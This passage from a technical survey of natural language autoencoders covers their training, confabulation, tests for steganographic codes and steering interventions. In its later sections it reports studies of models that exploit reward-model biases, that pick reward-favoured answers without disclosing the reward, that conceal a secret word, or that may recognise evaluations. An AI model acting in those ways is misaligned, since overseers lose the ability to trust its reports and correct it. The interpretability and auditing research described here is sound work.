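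The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short prompt, and a learned matrix and offset convert the vector at the last token into the reconstruction. In the three Claude models studied (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through.

These methods differ in where the activation enters and in what the model that reads it has learned:

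| Method | How the activation enters | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Replaces a placeholder at a chosen layer | None |
| SelfIE | Replaces five placeholders at layer 3 | None |
| LatentQA | Replaces placeholders at the first layer | Questions with known answers |
| Activation oracle | Added to placeholders after the second layer | Questions, classification, nearby text |
| NLA verbalizer | Replaces an embedding before the first layer | Summaries, then reconstruction |

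### The warm start

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the reconstructor would have nothing useful to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

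Claude's instructions are to imagine a language model that is about to predict the next token, and to list the four or five features that would matter most for the prediction. One text about a Korean political purge breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude mentions the formal historical style and the account of a cabinet meeting that is expected to follow, and notes that the title has to be completed first.

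After the warm start, the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4. But Claude writes the summaries from the text without seeing the activation, so they may include information the activation doesn't contain and omit information it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries also persists through later training. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, observe that the NLAs released for open models tend to produce three paragraphs, two about the wider context and a last one about the current token. This fits Claude's instructions, which require the last feature to describe the end of the text.

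### Training by reconstruction

The second stage needs no summaries. It trains both models to lower the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is a description that the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor predicts from z. To keep training stable, the researchers scale every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so training ignores the activation's original length.

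The reconstructor's part is ordinary regression. It receives a description, and the original activation is the correct answer, so gradient descent can adjust its weights directly. The verbalizer is harder to train because it produces separate words, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those with a high reward. The reward for a description is

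r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training on the open models uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. Their rewards are the negatives of these errors, so the average reward is −0.15. Training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of the other two. The reconstructor takes a regression step on the same batch, so the two models improve together.

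Because the reward does not depend on readability, some verbalizers in early experiments without a warm start ended up writing garbled text even though the FVE rose. A penalty on the verbalizer helps to prevent this. According to Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, who retrained NLAs on three open models, it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version:

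penalty = β × average of ln[P(z | current verbalizer) / P(z | warm-started verbalizer)]

The average is over descriptions that the current verbalizer writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current verbalizer gives a strange word a probability of 0.5 and the warm-started version gives it 0.01, that word alone adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to the logarithm. The verbalizer can still use the word, but only if the word improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

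Even with the penalty, the quality of the writing declines steadily during training. One cause may be the logarithm applied to the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added it to limit the effect of very large errors, but it no longer serves that purpose now that every activation has length 1. When they removed it in informal experiments, learning was slower, but the descriptions were much better written at the same FVE.

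Descriptions must also be under 500 tokens. The training activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer cannot copy out the whole text for the reconstructor to process again. It does sometimes quote parts of the text.

The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

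### What an FVE of 0.75 means

When the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, there is a simple relationship between the squared error and the cosine similarity:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

Suppose the activations have a variance (average squared distance from their mean) of 0.6. An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of this variance unexplained, so the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The average cosine similarity is then 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925, which corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees.

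| FVE | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.805 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.880 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.925 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.940 |

The cosines all look high because activations from the same layer tend to point in similar directions. With a variance of 0.6, always guessing the direction of the mean would give an average cosine of about 0.63. Even a cosine of 0.925 leaves an error vector about 39% as long as the activation (√0.15 ≈ 0.39).

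The squared error also rewards some kinds of information more than others. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve for a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the description could refer to, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The description "right or up" leaves two possibilities with an average of (0.5, 0.5), so the lowest error is about 0.59. The description "right or left" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is (0, 0) and the lowest error is 2, the same as with no description at all. Both descriptions rule out half of the possibilities, but training rewards only the first. Real activations are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but the example shows that a description can become more informative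 without earning a higher reward.

### Prediction tasks

Better reconstruction is of little use to a person unless the descriptions also become more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they do, using five prediction tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. A language model read the description and tried to give the right answer. The tasks include classifying the text, choosing its true continuation, and inferring a user's traits, such as gender or occupation. Others concern hints in a model's written reasoning and cases where a model deliberately gives a poor answer.

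Scores improved during training on all five tasks and for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. This may be because the warm-started verbalizer already described a text's topic and style well, leaving less to gain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons: the activation may not contain the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words.

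Across models, a higher FVE did not mean a better NLA. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tasks. The target models differ in many ways, so this comparison is hard to interpret. The tasks also don't show that an NLA is needed, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

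Lek and colleagues' results support the finding that training adds information. Their NLAs reached an FVE of about 0.75, with accuracies of 78 to 84% on classification and 96 to 98% on choosing the continuation. They also tested pairs of similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. They compared the probability of the right answer given the text's own description with its probability given the other text's description. After the warm start, the right answer was typically two to three times as probable with the text's own description. Within a few hundred training steps, it was roughly three to eleven times as probable, so the descriptions had come to include details specific to each text, though they also contained many confabulations.

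### Cycle-consistent activation oracles

Chalnev independently developed almost the same method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). A decoder describes an activation from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens, and an encoder turns the description back into an activation. The decoder first trains on about 50,000 examples of questions and token prediction, without summaries from a stronger model. It then trains for 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations as the reward.

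The cosine similarity reached about 0.8. If the activations had a variance of 0.6, this would be an FVE of only about 0.33, but the comparison is uncertain without their actual variance. The reconstructions could still be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

The descriptions missed a lot of information even so. Chalnev compared them with linear probes, using GPT-5 to answer questions from the descriptions:

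| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The decoder had seen only English during training, and adding text in other languages raised its accuracy on the last task to 78.5%. It did worse on arithmetic. Given the activation at the end of an unfinished calculation such as "4 * 7 =", it never gave a correct two-digit answer. A linear probe found the first digit every time, so that part of the answer was in the activation but missing from the description.

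The decoder often kept the structure of a situation but changed the details. For a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the training rewards guesses about the original text, because any text that puts the encoder in a similar state earns a high reward. The decoder can also add its own computations to the description. If it guesses that the text contains a sum, it might calculate the answer, and a reader could not tell whether that answer was in the activation.

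*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that another method, Oracle Lens, also describes activations in short phrases and can turn the phrases back into directions to reconstruct the activations.

### Free descriptions and direct questions

The verbalizer of an NLA describes an activation without being asked a specific question, which is useful when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Researchers could have used an oracle to confirm the idea only if they had thought to ask about Russian, and the question itself might have prompted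 the answer.

But a free description may never mention what a researcher cares about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to turn verbalizers for Opus 4.6 into oracles by training them on Pan and colleagues' questions. These oracles did better than one that started from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. But more reconstruction training beforehand didn't always help, and sometimes a verbalizer with only the warm start made the better oracle. Models that had first learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation often did about as well, and they were simpler and took less compute to train. For all these oracles, slightly rewording a question could raise or lower the score by about 10%.

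## Checking whether activation descriptions are true

An NLA can reconstruct an activation well from a description that contains false claims. To check the claims, a reader can compare them with the source text, rewrite or delete parts of the description to see whether the reconstruction changes, or try to change the model's behaviour with an edited description.

The source text is the easiest of these to consult, but the description is about the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Suppose a model reads an anonymous letter and wrongly infers that a nurse wrote it. The claim "the writer is a nurse" would correctly describe the activation, even though nothing in the text supports it. Conversely, if the letter mentions a river that has left no trace in the activation, a verbalizer's mention of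 a river would match the text only by chance.

### Comparing claims with the source text

Lek and colleagues gave a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each description together with the text up to the point where the activation came from. The judge split the description into separate claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. For the first two verdicts it had to quote the relevant passage. The researchers tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models:

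| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in those claims | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

In one source text, for example, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from a Qwen NLA gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two other wrong names.

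The judge skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because these can't be checked against the source text. The percentages leave out these claims, which someone auditing a model might care about most. They also depend on an automated judge and combine claims that the text contradicts with claims that it doesn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar check on their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the topic. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

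True claims were also more likely to recur than false ones. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. They recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that appear at several tokens. This is sensible, but a systematic mistake could recur too, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes all of them.

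### Why false descriptions can still be informative

The classification questions had 2 to 14 possible answers and mostly concerned general properties, such as topic, tense, sentiment or whether a name appears. A reader can answer such questions correctly from a description whose details are false. For example, the three names invented for Jonn Hart are wrong, but a reader could still infer that the text is in English, concerns a person and gives his real name. If a description makes one correct claim about the topic and adds four invented details, 80% of its claims are false, but a reader could still use it to answer any question about the topic correctly.

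Descriptions are less reliable on details. In tests with pairs of similar texts, such as the two about Alice, Bob and the book, the judge had a 50% chance of being right without a description. Based on the average log-probabilities that Lek and colleagues report, descriptions from a warm-started verbalizer raised the probability of the right answer to about 60 to 67%, and later training raised it to about 68 to 82%. The descriptions therefore contain some specific information, but a reader could easily confuse the lender with the borrower.

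Training made the descriptions more informative and less accurate at the same time. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and followed an index that combines false claims with bad writing:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R(t) is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims after t training steps, and D(t) is the number of writing defects per description. Both are relative to their values after the warm start, so the index begins at 1. The index rose as the FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

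The problem is smaller than these correlations suggest. If the share of false claims rose from 72% to 81% and the writing defects doubled, the index would reach about 1.56, and most of the increase would come from the writing defects. Measured separately, the share of claims that were false and the share of text they occupied rose by up to 11 percentage points. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more confabulation.

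In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The two studies used different models and judges, so it's unclear whether the larger models avoid the increase. But neither study found that training for reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

### Starting from false summaries

In a study of initialization that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers tested how much Claude's warm-start summaries matter by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changing only the summaries.

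In one version, every summary ended with the same sentence about destroying Carthage. The verbalizer copied the sentence at first, but reconstruction training removed it within 100 steps. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. A fixed sentiment takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, so training removes it.

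False claims about the text itself were much more persistent. The researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to each text, and trained an NLA from these. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the NLA's descriptions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
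| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false.

One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when instructed to write only falsehoods. The end of the text matters a lot for reconstruction. When the researchers trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied systematically with the text. If recipes always led to false claims about medieval bakers, a reconstructor could learn to associate "medieval bakers" with recipes.

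The experiment used one small model and only 20,000 documents, and larger NLAs do better. In the same study, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about names and other entities and 24% of its claims about details. Its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so a reader can't use FVE to decide which of two NLAs gives more accurate descriptions.

### Rewriting descriptions to look for hidden codes

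A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could also learn to hide information in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. For example, the order of the paragraphs could convey something that the words don't mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. These changes keep the meaning but would destroy a code based on exact wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

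Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, since both rewrites remove information. That's reasonable, but the second result also suggests that the reconstructor uses claims that can't all be true.

The tests would miss information encoded in the meaning of false claims. For example, the invented name "Kristopher Ellis" stays the same in French, so translation would preserve any information about the activation that the reconstructor gets from it. The tests are therefore good evidence that the verbalizers don't encode much in their exact wording, but they don't show that the reconstructor interprets the text as a person would.

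### Comparing descriptions with a dictionary

Another check is to compare a description with a sparse dictionary's decomposition of the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported the NLA's claims, but the agreement was hard to measure because the claims were often more specific than the latents. A latent for Korean history would fit a claim about a Korean king even if the description named the wrong king. Such agreement mostly confirms the description's theme, which is already its most reliable part.

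Dictionaries were more useful for testing a particular explanation. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary latent contributes to an output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the latent for the tool's result did.

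The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether this interpretation is right.

### Deleting or replacing one claim

If a claim describes something in the activation, removing it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text had a larger effect than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of removing a claim is only weak evidence of whether it is true.

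*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers another interpretation of these results. The reconstructor may respond to how close a claim's wording is to the activation, and true claims about a text are usually the closest. That would also explain why related false claims help more than unrelated ones.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing a single claim in each description with a false one, instead of deleting it, while keeping the text fluent. A surrogate scoring model matched descriptions to their activations among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time with the originals and 94.9% with the altered versions; chance was 2.5%. The false claim increased the reconstruction's angular error by 0.06 degrees, while using another activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees.

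The false claim raised the error so little because it moved the reconstruction almost at a right angle to the existing error. Suppose a reconstruction misses its target by 0.39 and a false claim moves it by 0.03. If the movement is exactly perpendicular to the existing error, the new error is √(0.39² + 0.03²), or about 0.391. Moving the same distance directly away from the target would give an error of 0.42. So a description can be very good at picking out its activation even when its score barely reflects whether one particular claim is true.

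### Editing a description to change behaviour

Interventions provide evidence of a different kind, because they test the target model as well as the reconstructor. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference:

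Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then moved the model's activation h at the line break in that direction:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the researchers reported an overall success rate of only about 50%, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

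In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test may therefore have failed on Opus 4.6 because of the layer used, though an inaccurate reconstruction could also explain the result.

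The new text in the rabbit edit contains the word "mouse", so adding that text's direction might make the word more likely without changing any plan. The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, whereas without the system prompt it always gave an odd one.

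The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", averaged the resulting directions over five descriptions, and added the average at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, and its output was always a number. Since the edit only reversed the reward, the effect is harder to explain as a boost to particular words in the output.

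This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, but a random direction is a weak control. A stronger one would be an edit about something else in the same prompt. The behaviour also depended on the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Opus 4.6.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Even a successful edit may not show that a description correctly explains the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld call a description sufficient if it contains enough information to recover the activation, and faithful if it correctly describes the activation's role in producing the output. They argue that reconstruction tests only sufficiency.

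In their example, a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from the target. The score therefore doesn't test whether the description's explanation of the activation is true.

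The interventions seem to count against this, since changing "reward" to "penalty" altered a claim about the model's motives and had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. The result shows that the activation affects the choice of number. It doesn't show whether the activation encodes a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because any of these could produce the same result. They also point out that the evidence about behaviour came from steering the model, not from the score. A word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly would have scored equally well.

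Their argument is convincing as a criticism of the score, but less so as a criticism of the descriptions themselves. The reconstructor turned words about rewards into a direction with a sensible effect on behaviour, which would be surprising if those words were arbitrary. Identifying and explaining are also harder to separate than the example suggests. "The next line will rhyme on 'rabbit'" helps to identify an activation and is also a prediction about what the model will do.

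The problem is more serious when nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away.

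Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. This is a good objection to the comparisons between prompts. It is weaker against the steering test, which used a direction found by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not. Even that direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation.

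One proposed practical check builds on the rabbit experiment. A researcher edits the explanatory part of a description and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does, the researcher applies the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and tests whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

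### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge

A correct description may also come more from the verbalizer than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether verbalizers reveal anything about a target model that can't be learned from its input text. The researchers gave an ordinary language model only the text and had it answer the same questions as the verbalizers. It did at least as well as the verbalizers on feature-extraction tasks, so such tasks can't show that a verbalizer provides any insight into the target model.

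The researchers also trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from a single activation, then had a language model answer questions using the reconstructed text. If this method works as well as a verbalizer, the verbalizer might just be recovering the text and reasoning about it with its own knowledge.

These experiments predate NLAs and used Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer, but the same question applies to NLAs. The best evidence that NLA descriptions can go beyond the input comes from a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA without those documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for a prompt as general as "What is your hidden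 goal?"

Nobody could infer the Oxford study from that prompt. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the modified Haiku 3.5, so its weights contained the same knowledge, and it could have recited the study instead of reading it from the activation. An NLA trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If both verbalizers started from the modified model, reciting what they already knew would not easily explain this difference. Starting a verbalizer from the unmodified model would be a cleaner test of whether the information came from the activation.

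### Attempts to reduce false claims

Some researchers now train verbalizers for accuracy as well as reconstruction, or change what the verbalizers reconstruct. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation back into its source text without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions using only the recovered text. A reader can check that text to see whether a mistake was already in it or came from the second model.

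The method, called AVPO, samples eight versions of the text for each activation and trains the model to prefer the better ones. Its reward is

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether the version preserves the gist, D whether it preserves details, and A how well its names and numbers match the source. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on one-sentence summaries of patients, a kind of text that was not in its training data:

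| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct age (within 2 years) | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, mainly because it usually gave no name. Preference training made its descriptions more accurate about the general meaning but reduced their accuracy on sex to the level of guessing without any information. It also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs on the main test set from 0.6% to 28.4% when Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations. The comparison did not include an NLA. AVPO is designed to recover the source text, rather than what the model has inferred beyond it.

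A more direct approach is to reward an NLA for claims that pass a fact-check. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that this makes descriptions truthful while keeping the information needed for reconstruction, but the full paper is still in preparation. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text would push descriptions away from what the activation alone contains. In the example of the anonymous letter, a fact-checker would penalize the verbalizer for correctly reporting the model's mistaken belief about the nurse. Lek and colleagues instead change the reconstruction reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, lowers the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, but only to between 61 and 73%.

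*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the target model so that the relevant information is easier to decode from its activations. A linear probe can then check a claim without relying on the reconstructor. This could help developers who are willing to modify a model, but it doesn't verify descriptions of a model they have to study unchanged.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce false claims with extensions that also let an NLA use activations from several layers and tokens. They test whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint has misled the model, or expose a fabrication that the model doesn't admit to. Every test score improved early in training, but some could get worse with further training. Someone training an NLA for auditing should therefore use tests like these to decide when to stop, even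 if the FVE is still rising.

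## What words keep and lose of feature strength

Even a description with no false claims may omit how strong each feature is. Ordinary language has few words for degree, a description has limited room, and training may not reward a verbalizer for mentioning strength. Longer descriptions could provide more room and different training could reward mentioning strength, but neither would overcome the limits of ordinary language.

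### Words as ranges of strength

Suppose a latent's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9, and a description says "weak" for 0 to 3, "medium" for 3 to 6 and "strong" for 6 to 9. A reader who guesses the middle of the range is never off by more than 1.5. Values spread evenly over a range of width R have a variance of R²/12. That gives 81/12 = 6.75 for the full range and 9/12 = 0.75 within the range of one word, so the words lose a ninth of the variance and keep 89%. With n words of equal width, each range has width R/n, and

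share of variance kept = 1 − [(R/n)²/12] / [R²/12] = 1 − 1/n²

For a single feature whose strength is evenly spread over its range, a choice of two words keeps 75% of the variance in strength, five words keep 96%, and ten keep 99%, so a handful of words is nearly as good as a number.

The words do worse if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Suppose activation strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If "weak" ends at 3 and "medium" at 6, about 95% of activations are "weak" and the three words keep only half of the variance. Moving the boundaries to about 1 and 2.6 raises this to 82%. But the best boundaries differ between latents, so "strong" might mean 4 for a rabbit latent and 40 for a verse latent, and the reader would have to know both scales.

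When many latents are active at once, some get the same word, and the reader can't tell which of them is stronger. If their strengths are independent and evenly spread, this happens to a third of pairs. Fifty active latents form 1,225 pairs, so about 400 pairs would be tied.

Overlapping latents can also turn small rounding errors into large ones. For example, the two slanted latents from the discussion of massive activations have directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). At strengths of 10 and 9, they add up to (9.5, 0.87), because their second entries nearly cancel. If 10 is described as "strong" and 9 as "medium", and the reader takes these to mean 12 and 7, the sum becomes (9.5, 4.35), and the second entry is five times its correct value.

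### The room in a description

One can compare a list of latents with a text by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With N latents in the dictionary and k of them active, naming the active ones takes

log₂ [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] bits

Identifying which 50 latents are active out of 16 million, the size of the GPT-4 dictionary, takes about 980 bits. (Each name takes 24 bits, or about 1,200 in total, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves 214.) Giving each strength 8 bits, enough for 256 levels, adds 400 bits, for a total of about 1,380. Using "weak", "medium" and "strong" instead would add only 79 bits. Most of the bits are therefore used to record which latents are active, not how strongly.

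*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a study of passing information to AI agents as vectors instead of words, gives n log₂|V| bits as the most that a text of n tokens can carry, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 16.6 bits per token, or about 8,300 bits for the 500 tokens that an NLA may use. This limit is six times the size of the list, but a text reaches it only if all token sequences are equally likely, including the gibberish that makes up most of them.

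Readable text carries much less, because its words are partly predictable. If a language model predicts a text with an average loss of 2.0, as in the earlier example of loss recovered, each token carries 2.0/ln 2, or about 2.9 bits. Five hundred tokens would carry about 1,440 bits, barely enough for the list. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers Anthropic released for open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. At 2.9 bits per token, 130 tokens carry about 375 bits. To fit the whole list into 130 tokens, each token would have to carry more than 10 bits.

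These figures are rough, because the loss of 2.0 is an assumption and the count for the list treats every set of 50 latents as equally likely. In practice, latents for related things are often active together, so a reader who sees "humorous verse" can guess several of the others. Still, a verbalizer with 130 tokens has to leave a lot out, and has little room to include the strength of everything it mentions.

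### Lost lengths

NLAs discard some information about strength before the verbalizer writes anything. They scale every activation to the same length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). If the two entries are the strengths of two features, scaling preserves their ratio but not their size. The reward therefore depends only on direction. It is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for an opposite one, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The verbalizer's input also has a fixed length, so it couldn't report the original length even if training rewarded that.

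Scaling also makes each feature's size depend on the other active features. Suppose "rabbit" has a strength of 3 and "verse" a strength of 4, and their directions are perpendicular. The activation has length 5, so scaling reduces "rabbit" to 0.6. If a third perpendicular feature is also active at a strength of 12, the length is 13 and scaling reduces "rabbit" to about 0.23, although its original strength is still 3.

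The lost lengths can differ a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a few activations in Gemma-3-27B are far longer than the rest. Gao and colleagues' dictionaries also lose the length, while those in Gemma Scope 2 keep it. Researchers can restore a length they have stored separately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a whole activation in the rhyme experiment, they gave the reconstruction the length of the original.

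Describing several activations together also makes feature strength ambiguous, because a feature that is strong in their average may have been very strong at one token or moderately strong at many. To reduce the computation needed for long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B to describe averages of up to 256 neighbouring activations, after scaling each one to the same length. In an average of 16 activations, a feature present in only one keeps a sixteenth of its scaled strength, while a feature present in all 16 keeps its full strength. In models trained to conceal a secret word, the word was readable mainly at the start of the reply, so descriptions of wider averages revealed it less often. When the model had invented a fact, such descriptions revealed the invention more often, until the averages extended beyond the invented passage.

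### Why reconstruction rewards only the average

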